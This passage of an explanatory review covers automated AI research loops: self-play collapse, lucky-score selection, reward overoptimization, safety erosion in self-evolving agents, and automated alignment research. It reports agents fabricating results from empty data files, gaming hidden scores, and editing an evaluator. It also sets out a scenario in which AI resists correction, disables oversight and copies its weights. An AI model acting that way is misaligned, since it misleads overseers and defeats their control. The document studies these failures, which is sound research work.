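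With the gate off, the same solver learned to give matching answers whether or not they were right. Within about 200 steps, it earned nearly the maximum reward with almost no correct answers. Rewarding answers that matched the real output didn't help on Python, because the proposer began writing programs whose output changed from run to run, which left the solver with nothing stable to learn. The artificial language doesn't allow such programs, and solvers rewarded this way there stayed close to their starting accuracy.

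Adding outside evidence to one part of a loop can speed up a failure in another. When the gate was off and the solver optimized only for agreement, the loop collapsed faster if the proposer had access to real outputs. Pu and colleagues think this is because such a proposer writes cleaner problems, which make it easier for the solver's answers to converge.

In the loop with no real outputs in either reward, they also tried a leaky gate, which let through a set percentage of the programs that failed the check. At a leak of 5%, the solver's reward began to diverge from its true accuracy on the training problems, but accuracy on a separate test fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak of 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, an average over several kinds of test stayed slightly above its starting level, so a team watching only that average would have missed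 the collapse.

The 5% leak did more damage when it began after 150 steps with a strict gate. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% for the run that kept the strict gate. Either the timing of a leak matters or results vary a lot between runs, and either would make it hard to name a safe level.

Even with a strict gate, the proposer eventually ran out of useful new problems, and fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the training data. Learning slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems. Other designs may last longer. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports more than 250 steps of improvement with three interacting roles, compared with 45 solver steps for an earlier system called R-Zero. But a loop that is still improving may be losing variety. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found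 that a model's outputs became less varied during self-play, though more slowly when the researchers stopped training the proposer.

### Why nobody knows the minimum

Chen and colleagues conclude that practical systems don't need to run fully closed, but that no one has established how little outside evidence is enough.

The amount of outside evidence a loop needs depends on what one wants to keep. A loop needs about 69 fresh examples per round to have an even chance of seeing an answer with a 1% share in any given round, and about 693 for an answer with a 0.1% share. A loop could therefore maintain its average score with very little fresh data while losing rare cases that matter. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to estimate the chance that coverage of rare outputs will fall below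 a chosen level within a set number of rounds. Such an estimate seems more useful than a universal minimum because it lets a developer decide how much risk to accept.

The theoretical results also conflict. Turgeman and Tirer find that any fixed share of real data is enough, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough and that the effective amount of human data needed is greater than earlier work implied. Different set-ups may explain part of the conflict. Fitting a bell curve to an ever-growing pool is a very easy case, and convergence after unlimited rounds is a different goal from good performance after ten.

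Results from training on fixed sets of problems don't carry over to self-play either. Pu and colleagues cite work on such training in which a checker that mislabeled up to 15% of items gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. A related theory predicts that this training will work as long as the checker accepts valid items more often than invalid ones. The gate with a 40% leak easily met that condition, since it accepted every valid program, but the loop still collapsed. Bad problems that entered the training data changed what the proposer wrote next. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), which rewarded a small model for agreeing with itself on multiple-choice questions, the outcome near the threshold depended on the random seed and the learning rate.

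Outside evidence also has no common unit. A proof check, an hour of a researcher's attention and a page of fresh human text can all correct a loop, but nobody knows how much of one can replace another. Researchers could still measure how much outside evidence a particular research loop needs by fixing the model, task and budget, varying the share of keep-or-discard decisions that rest on outside evidence, and tracking a held-out score over many rounds. The leaky-gate experiment comes close to this design, but it uses a small model that predicts the output of short programs. A company's research loop also gets outside evidence from the web pages its agents read, the human text its base model was trained on and the people who choose its tasks, so even measuring the current amount would be difficult.

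## When does the score rise without real improvement?

Outside evidence usually reaches a research loop as a score, and a score can rise while the model stays the same or gets worse. The loop may have picked a lucky result or found a change that suits a flawed test, or an agent may have cheated, for example by reporting an experiment it never ran. Rerunning the winner exposes luck, but a flawed test gives the same inflated score every time, and an agent that cheated once can cheat again. Researchers often use "reward hacking" for both overfitting to a flawed test and outright cheating, so it can be unclear which one a published rate measures.

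### The luckiest of 150 methods

Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods and measures each with a standard error of 3 points, so that about two thirds of the measurements land within 3 points of the true score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest measurement will on average be about 2.65 standard errors, or 8 points, too high. More than half of that overestimate arises in the first 10 attempts, when the highest measurement is already 4.6 points too high on average. With 1,000 attempts, the overestimate rises only to 9.7 points.

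Real methods differ in quality, so selection usually finds one that is better than average. If their true qualities also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2, and the winner scores about 11 points above average. On average, half of that lead is real, so the winning score overstates the gain twofold.

A loop that keeps the lucky score as its record can also reject later methods that are real improvements. In the first example, the record is 8 points too high, so a later method that really is 5 points better has only about a one in six chance of beating it. It would look to anyone reading the log as though the agent had run out of ideas.

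The remedy is to rerun the winner and quote only the new runs. Averaging nine new runs brings the standard error down to 1 point, and the result has no selection bias because nobody used those runs to choose the winner. Reducing the bias to 1 point by averaging repeated runs of every method instead would take about 63 runs per method, or roughly 9,500 in total. But if the team reruns ten finalists once each and quotes the best rerun, the bias can be up to 4.6 points again.

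Noise also affects loops that improve the research agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a Weco AI system that rewrites a research agent's harness while the underlying models stay fixed. An inner agent works on a set of research tasks within a fixed budget. An outer agent reads the grades of earlier versions and rewrites the best one so far. The new version replaces that one only if its average grade is higher. The grade varies with luck in the inner agent's search and with noise in scoring what it found, so a worse agent can replace a better one, and every later rewrite then builds on it.

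The same noise left the researchers unable to tell whether the gains compound. They put one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop, ran it three times for 50 steps, and compared it with a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. Three runs each were too few to say which agent was better at improving agents, and more runs would have cost too much.

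### When optimising goes too far

Fresh runs don't help if the test itself rewards the wrong thing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration. It studies learned rewards, where a model trained on human preferences scores another model's answers. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model supplied the "true" scores instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score highly on one of them. The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

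One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and his co-authors found that the true gain roughly follows

gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). The constant α reflects how well the imitation tracks true quality at the start, and β how quickly its errors take over. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. To lose the whole gain, one would have to pick the best of about 24 million. Training the model against the reward follows a different curve with the same rise and fall, and it can move a model much further. Larger reward models, and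 more data to train them on, put off the decline.

Later work has found similar gaps with executed tests, which involve no learned reward. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents cited by Srikanth and colleagues, found that the gap between the feedback an agent sees and its results on hidden tests grew as tasks became longer and more complex. This matters for research loops because agents now work on them for days.

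### A-Evolve-Training

The most detailed example from a research loop comes from Amazon. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's open Nemotron family for four rounds over several weeks. The target was an NVIDIA contest with logic puzzles that require the solver to work out a hidden rule. People wrote the starting code and the loop's rules, then did not intervene until the final submission.

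Each round began with eight identical agents and a fresh copy of the starting code. One agent reran the baseline to measure noise, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. Another agent collected the results into a standard report, which a "meta agent" used to rewrite the search instructions for the next round. The agents could edit their own copies of the training code, but not the master copy, the evaluation or the meta agent's rules. An earlier design, in which specialised agents passed half-finished work to one another, failed. Shi and colleagues think this was because untracked changes piled up and made the results impossible to compare.

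The loop had its own development score, and it also received scores from the contest's public leaderboard:

| Round | Main focus | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-written baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining gains and measuring noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | The weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes likely to carry over to the contest | 0.89 | 0.86 |

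The development and leaderboard scores rose together until round 3. Equation puzzles apparently weren't what limited the model in the contest, although they had looked like the obvious weakness, stuck at about 0.65 on the development test. The agents found ways to raise that to as much as 0.82, which pushed the overall development score to a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When the loop gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the model got worse at them on the development test but no worse on the leaderboard.

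The meta agent then revised its instructions to ask for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and on 1 June 2026 it ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries.

Shi and colleagues call this discovery because the loop "changed what counted as evidence", but that seems too strong. Under the meta agent's fixed rules, the leaderboard was authoritative and the gap between the two scores was to be used for calibration, so people had already decided which score to believe if the two differed. The loop did identify which puzzles caused the gap, and it tested the explanation in both directions, which is good research practice that a human team under pressure might skip. But we can't tell from this episode whether a loop with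 only its development score would have found any sign of a problem.

It is also hard to tell whether the new strategy helped. The leaderboard score rose by 0.01 in round 4, the same gain as in round 3. By round 2, differences between random seeds had already made small gains on the development test untrustworthy. Repeating runs would settle this, but each repeat means another full training run of a 30-billion-parameter model. Once a loop uses the leaderboard to choose its strategy, the leaderboard becomes a proxy too. A set of new puzzles that had never influenced the loop would be a better check on the final model.

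Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one unreplicated campaign, on one base model and one contest. They have also run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but have no human results to compare with those runs. I think the episode is decent evidence that a loop can correct its course when people give it a trusted outside score and tell it to watch the gap. Someone could test the stronger claim by planting flaws in a development test, withholding the rule about which score to trust, and counting how often the loop detects the flaws.

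### Results that agents invent

Amazon's loop got its leaderboard scores from a contest that the agents didn't run. A lot of research has no outside score like this, and readers depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on 33 research tasks that nobody could honestly complete because, for example, a data file was empty or a required service was unavailable. The correct response was to stop and explain why. Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 of 231 runs, or 15.6%. The paper's headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs with poor methods but no misconduct.

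Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct in 1 of its 33 tasks, GPT 5.2 in 2 and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. No model peeked at test data or reported only its favourable metrics, perhaps because textbooks warn against both so often. Misconduct was most common in tasks with missing data and tasks with an explicit constraint to break, at 7 of 21 runs each. In one missing-data run, Claude received a file of sensor readings that had column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for nonexistent machines.

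The agents' standard instructions had told them not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the missing-data tasks with and without those instructions, 63 times each. Without them, undisclosed fabrication fell from 13 runs to 2. But the number of runs that an agent completed with synthetic data barely changed, from 36 to 35. The pressure mostly affected whether agents admitted the substitution. (The paper also says that all seven models generated synthetic data across the missing-data tasks, which is hard to square with a rate of 57% in its own repeated runs.)

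Some of these failures look more like cheating than confusion. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a code comment noting a possible fix for a flaw in the analysis, then dropped the fix and reported a precise return on advertising that the data could not support. The comment suggests that the model could recognise the problem, though it doesn't prove intent. Yang and colleagues blame training that rewards finished tasks and rarely rewards a justified refusal.

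The exact rates are unreliable because each category had only three tasks, and the authors did the labelling themselves without measuring how well they agreed. The models are also older than today's best. But *PRBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents tried to reproduce physics papers. After a simulation failed, some agents filled the required files with rough approximations or made-up values. The files had the right format, so the problem was hard to spot without going back through the run.

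Even rare fabrication can do a lot of damage in a loop that selects for high scores. If 1% of attempts report an inflated result, the chance of at least one among 150 attempts is about 78%, and a loop that keeps the highest score is likely to select it. Later agents read the false result in the log and build on it. This is a good reason to discard the score of any run caught cheating, as *PostTrainBench* did when agents trained on test questions.

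### Which defences help?

Hidden tests are the most common defence. AIDE², for example, used them at two levels. The inner agents saw only public scores while they worked, and the outer loop graded them on private data. The outer loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites over eight days. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of Weco's human-designed agent. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

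Although the private grade was hidden from the inner level of the system, the outer agent had been reading it all along, and the loop had selected for it. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four. But an agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, though the two agents were nearly identical on the weather task. The later rise in the private grade therefore didn't reflect improvement on every benchmark.

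The researchers also measured reward hacking on a separate set of tasks. Each agent sped up kernels (low-level routines) that were timed in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernels into real training code to see how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the starting agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-designed agent in 39%. Selection for hidden scores didn't make hacking worse, which is encouraging. But the final agent hacked the reward in about nine fewer cases than the starting agent and about three fewer than the human-designed one. Nobody knows which rewrites were responsible for the fall. One obvious candidate, a rule against picking lucky high scores, never changed which result the agent picked.

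Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that checks apparent gains for reward hacks and random variation before it counts them. On one benchmark, an agent has five minutes on a single chip to train the best small language model it can. The previous best solution came from a public community of people and their agents. Recursive removed what it called minor reward hacks from that solution and ran it on ten random seeds before comparing it with its own. The cleaned-up solution averaged 0.9372 on a measure of prediction error, and Recursive's reached 0.9109, which the company equates to training about 1.3 times as fast. In the NanoGPT speedrun, its gain was only 2.2 seconds on a record of 79.7 seconds, so small that repeated runs matter a lot.

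The community's best solution also contained hacks, so people miss them too. Recursive reported its own results, though it has published artefacts for others to inspect. It also picked benchmarks with clear metrics, little noise and evaluators it could harden, which many research tasks don't have.

Outsiders often can't repeat the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Without a record of the failed attempts, a reader can't tell whether a result was the best of 3 or the best of 300, and so can't correct for luck. Records are also the main way to catch fabrication, though reading them is slow. Yang and colleagues gave language models a checklist and asked them to do the annotators' job, but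 the models' accuracy stayed below 85%, even with the full record.

Using several measures helps if their flaws are unrelated. A change that exploits a quirk of one test probably won't raise the score on another, so a gap between the two scores is a warning, as it was in Amazon's loop. Averaging both tests into one score loses much of this benefit, because the loop can raise the average by exploiting whichever test is easier. It is more useful to keep the extra test out of what the loop optimises and use it only as a check. Two tests can also share a flaw. For example, if two language models both give higher scores to long answers, their agreement is weak evidence of quality.

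The loop should also be unable to edit its evaluator, which rules out the simplest ways of making the scoring more lenient. The loop can still exploit the evaluator's existing flaws. Anthropic removed the answers from its automated alignment researchers' workspace and scored their submissions remotely, but the agents still found ways to game the score. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

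Sometimes an evaluator does need editing. One of AIDE²'s hidden scoring scripts failed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch to prevent this. As Srikanth and colleagues point out, the system repaired the evaluator when it might have exploited it, but this also means a rewrite could affect how the scoring ran. Some of the gain on that task may have come from the repair. It would be safer if the agent reported the fault, a person fixed it, and the team rescored the earlier candidates with the repaired script.

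A fixed evaluator also becomes less useful as an agent improves. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, its progress slows or stalls. Researchers there, with collaborators at NVIDIA and Flower Labs, propose a method for self-improving agents to get past this limit. When the test is replaced, however, a higher score may only mean that the new test is easier. People can choose the new test themselves and run the previous winners on it as well. This makes scores comparable again, but it takes more computing time and more work from the people who have to judge whether the new test is any good.

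## Does safety survive repeated automated changes?

Amazon's loop chose between models by how well they solved logic puzzles. If one had also become more likely to help with a cyberattack, its score would have stayed the same and the loop could have kept it. Any loop that selects only for capability can lose safety this way. Researchers have mostly found such losses when they looked for them in self-evolving agents, which change their own model, memory, tools or way of working as they complete tasks.

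### How safety weakens by accident

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four kinds of change. The most direct is a change to the model's weights. All the models they tested became less safe after self-play on coding tasks with a method called Absolute-Zero, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 steps of training. Presumably the refusals depend on some of the same weights as the coding skills, and the coding reward doesn't protect them.

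Some of those were base models, which have had little safety training to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) is more informative because it followed three models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, that had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training with two methods, their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to around 70–75%.

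An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent, work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and record strategies that worked. With those notes in its prompt, the agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code. They also used AFlow to search for the best sequence of steps for a programming benchmark. The winning sequence wrote three solutions independently and then chose among them. On harmful requests, the last step tended to select the most complete solution. In one case it rejected a harmless simulation and selected a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server.

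| Change | Response to requests for harmful code | Before (%) | After (%) | After a simple fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Harmful code succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Harmful code succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The fixes were extra instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. They recovered only part of the loss.

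An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memories. In a simulation of 100 customer-service interactions, an agent behaved safely until about round 60. After granting an unreasonable refund and receiving a high rating, it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The researchers also wrote memories of this kind for 40 test cases. Leading models, including GPT-5, followed the remembered pattern against someone's interests in more than 60% of cases, and never acted unsafely without the memories. Because the researchers designed these memories to be tempting, the 60% figure doesn't measure how often an agent's own memories would mislead it.

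When an agent saves a tool it wrote, any flaw in the tool can recur each time the agent uses it. For example, an agent might save a tool for unpacking archives and later use it on an archive built to reach files outside the intended folder. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In a little over half of those failures the saved tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. These results don't measure how much harm reuse adds, because an agent writing new code each time might make the same mistakes.

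Later studies found a similar trade-off between capability and safety. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), letting agents save skills from past work made them more useful in 15 of 21 settings but more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. An agent can save a useful procedure from a successful run with an unsafe step still in it. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by evolved agents (32%), compared with 833 in the same number of attempts by unevolved agents (24%). The tasks were meant to put agents under pressure, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

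### How a flaw reaches the next generation

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain these results by analogy with evolution. Suppose two coding agents both find a way around a permission check. One forgets it, while the other saves it as a skill, gets a high task score for using it, and produces records that developers use to train a new model. Both agents made the same mistake, but the loop selected and passed on only the second agent's.

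They describe six forms that the resulting risk can take:

1. Intent drift: the agent's priorities move away from its intended goals, for instance from reliable findings towards publishable ones.
2. Error accumulation: later updates build on earlier mistakes.
3. Experience contamination: false, biased or malicious information enters the material that the agent keeps.
4. Safety-property erosion: a constraint that used to hold becomes less reliable.
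5. Evaluator drift and selection distortion: the standard for accepting updates changes, or a fixed but biased standard keeps favouring unsafe ones.
6. Inheritance and propagation: a flaw reaches successor models or other agents.

These risks overlap, and one update can cause several of them. Gong and colleagues also sort them by where they arise: in stored memories and tools, in the model's weights, in the evaluator and its feedback, in the underlying hardware and basic software, and in the procedure that produces the updates. A flaw in that procedure could do the most damage. A bad skill affects the tasks that use it, while a change that lets skills skip their security check affects every skill the agent learns afterwards.

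One of their proposed measures separates the risk of the changes a loop proposes from the risk added by how it selects among them. Suppose a loop proposes two equally likely changes, one of which would make the agent act harmfully 10% of the time and the other 30%. The average risk of the proposals is 20%. If the loop always keeps the second because it scores better, selection adds 10 percentage points of risk. To calculate this, developers have to save and test the rejected changes, which a loop might otherwise discard.

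If a model scores worse after an update, the update may not be the cause, because the tasks or the test may also have changed. Gong and colleagues recommend starting with two identical copies, freezing part of one, and judging both with the same outside test. Much of the evidence behind their taxonomy comes from single rounds of training, and they list as an open problem whether updates that are safe individually remain safe in combination.

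### Twenty generations

Suppose each generation of models keeps some safety property, such as refusing to write malware, with probability 0.99, whatever happened in earlier generations. The chance of keeping it through 20 generations is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With a probability of 0.95 per generation, the chance is about 36%. A safe system needs many such properties. If it has ten, and each is kept independently with probability 0.99 per generation, the chance that all ten last for 20 generations is about 13%.

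For a property to have a 95% chance of lasting 20 generations, each generation would need about a 99.7% chance of keeping it. Developers couldn't establish that rate from experience, because even being 95% confident that the true rate is above 99% would require about 300 generations in a row without a failure.

This calculation assumes that a lost property never returns. Suppose instead that each generation has a 5% chance of losing it and that, once it is lost, each later generation has a 20% chance of restoring it. Over many generations, the chance of having the property then settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. But there is a 64% chance that the property is lost at least once in the first 20 generations.

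Loops that become less safe sometimes recover. *DoppelVet* (2026) ran agents through ten generations of self-updates with monitoring and rollback turned off. Safety degraded at some point for 30.4% of starting points but was still degraded at the end for only 7.8%, so about three quarters of the loops that became less safe had recovered by the tenth generation. Later updates may have overwritten the harmful ones by chance.

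Restoring safety can be harder than this suggests. When Shao and colleagues gave an Absolute-Zero model extra safety training after its self-play, the share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-play. Some flaws also persist after their cause is removed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes poisoned benchmarks that led coding agents to store unsafe instructions, which still affected the agents' descendants after further evolution on clean tasks.

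The risk may also differ between lines of descent. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that lasting failures were concentrated in a few of the paths that agents took, so average performance could improve while some paths got much worse. Suppose half of all lines keep a property with probability 0.99 per generation and the other half with probability 0.91. The average starts at 0.95, but after 20 generations 48% of lines still have the property, compared with 36% if every line had a probability of 0.95. In the riskier half, though, only 15% still have it. A company that builds all its successors from one model can't spread this risk, because they all inherit the same flaws.

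Drift may also slow down. In the *Circuit Anchors* experiments, refusal rates fell 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and later levelled off above 70%. If they had kept falling at the same proportional rate, they would have ended near 60%. The models may have stopped learning much from those tasks, in which case new tasks in the next generation could restart the decline.

### Putting safety inside the loop

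All these loops improved something else and lost safety as a side effect. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, instead built a loop that selects for safety. Each round has three stages:

1. Three automated methods attack the current model, and the attacks that get harmful answers become training material.
2. The system tries combinations of attack data and training method in short runs, and keeps up to two that improve safety most.
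3. It trains with these at full scale, adjusts the recipe according to the results, and picks the safest model that passes a gate.

To pass, a model must resist attacks better than the current model on prompts kept out of training. It must also follow instructions and answer harmless requests nearly as well as the original model, within a small tolerance. Without this condition, a model could pass by refusing everything. (*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) deals with the same problem in agents by checking separately for unauthorised actions and for completion of permitted work.)

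Comparing each round's model with the original stops small losses from adding up. If each check allowed a one-point loss from the previous round, a model could lose 20 points in 20 rounds and still pass every check. If the baseline is always the original model, the total allowed loss stays at one point.

The table shows results for four models. X-Teaming is an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, and the loop never trained on it. GPQA tests graduate-level science.

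| Model | Accepted rounds | X-Teaming attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | GPQA score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 83.8 → 86.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 | 87.4 → 88.4 |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 | 72.2 → 73.7 |

On average, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 86% to 31%. This is good evidence that the models learned more than how to resist particular attacks. X-Teaming succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of four leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested for comparison. The loop wasn't always necessary, since one existing training method, MAGIC, got Qwen to the same 17%. But MAGIC barely helped DeepSeek, which supports searching for a recipe that suits each model.

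Ministral lost five points on GPQA and about three on a test of general knowledge. The gate tested neither, so it couldn't reject a model for these losses. Both losses come from single runs, so some of the difference may be noise.

ReSI has not yet shown that safety survives repeated automated changes. The loop stopped after one to three accepted rounds because no further candidate passed the gate, and its search procedure and tests stayed fixed. It also trained the models only for safety, not capability. A harder test would alternate ReSI with capability training and check whether the safety gains remain after each round of capability training.

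### Do small steps keep drift visible?

Testing each small change before making the next, and going back if something gets worse, can help preserve safety, but the benefit depends a lot on the test. In *DoppelVet*, with checks turned on, only 0.43% of starting points led to degraded safety at any stage, and none had degraded safety by the end. The loop still accepted about 90% of the safe updates available to it. The safeguards in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* did less well. They halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of improvements missed from zero to 16.5%. The tests used to choose updates agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time.

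Small steps can also make a decline harder to see. Suppose a model refuses 97% of harmful requests, the rate falls by one percentage point each generation, and developers test every generation on a new sample of 400 requests. The measured difference between one generation and the next has a standard error of more than one point, so each drop looks like noise. After five generations, the gap from the original model is about three standard errors, which is large enough to detect easily. Developers should therefore compare each model with a fixed early version as well as with its predecessor. Comparing with the early version helps less with sudden changes, such as the refund agent's, and not at all with harms that the tests don't cover.

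Anthropic has warned that misalignment in present models could compound. This would be worse than gradually losing a safety property, because the flaw itself would grow. Suppose a model undermines its instructions in 1% of its work, and each generation makes this 20% more common in the next. After 20 generations, the rate is about 38%. If each generation instead makes it 20% less common, it almost disappears. The experiments on self-evolving agents don't show which is more likely at a large laboratory, because none of their agents designed and trained a successor. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve safety.

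In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that a failure could become impossible to undo. Capability research is easier to score than alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), so automation is likely to speed up capability research more. Better AI then speeds up further research, which leaves less time to study each system before a more capable one arrives. A misaligned system far more capable than people might hide its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement. If it did, developers could no longer go back to an earlier model, retrain the system or pause.

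In the earlier example, this would reduce the chance of restoring a lost property from 20% to zero, so the 64% chance of losing it at some point would matter more than the 80% chance of having it at any given time. Small steps therefore help only while people can still reverse them.

Lermen's case for speed is weaker than the case for irreversibility. It uses a simple model in which capability grows in proportion to itself, and assumes that automated research overcomes bottlenecks such as slow experiments and limited hardware. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggest that research isn't yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way. The later stages of Lermen's scenario, such as taking over other companies' data centres, also need abilities that Lermen accepts current models may lack. But the early stages need less, and Lermen points out that AI systems have already disabled oversight, acquired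 cryptocurrency and copied model weights to other servers, though only as separate events.

Reversal can also fail for the more ordinary reason that other systems have already learned from the faulty version. Gong and colleagues note that deleting a bad skill or restoring an old model doesn't remove what those systems learned. Developers would need records of which tools, training data and successor models came from the faulty version, and would have to test each of them again.

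## Can AI systems do alignment research reliably?

If automated changes can erode a model's safety, someone has to find and repair the damage in every generation, and AI companies hope agents can do much of this work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up building their successors. Two experiments suggest that they can when the problem has a score to measure success. Much of alignment research has no such score, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

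### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems on tasks that the systems do better than people. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a strong one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. In the main task, a student model with 4 billion parameters had to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The agents had to train it using only unreliable labels from a teacher model with half a billion parameters.

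The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

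The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding data. A second method worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code. The researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's existing preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. Even so, nobody has yet shown that the agents' discoveries help at the scale of a real product.

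These agents gamed their score in ways none of the authors had predicted, even though the answers were kept out of their workspace. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in score. On the maths data they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, and on the coding data they ran the programs. These tricks can raise the score without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

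Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in his newsletter *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026), where he called proposing research directions the only meaningful human role in the study. His description omits that people also chose the problem, built the datasets and caught the cheating. The next study tested whether directions proposed by humans help at all.

### Five agents and ten alignment failures

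In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme released in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. The failures include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (saying something the model knows to be false under pressure from a user), and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data the model processes). The others are jailbreaks, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The agents worked on one failure at a time, each in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers chose models with plenty of room to improve.

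Each run began with a survey of published methods by four agents. Five other agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of them repeated the same cycle:

1. The agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it. The system froze this text before training, so the agent couldn't adjust its explanation to fit the result.
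3. Two AI monitors read the code. One rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model, and the other rejected code that didn't match the description.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
5. A separate evaluator tested the trained model and returned the scores.

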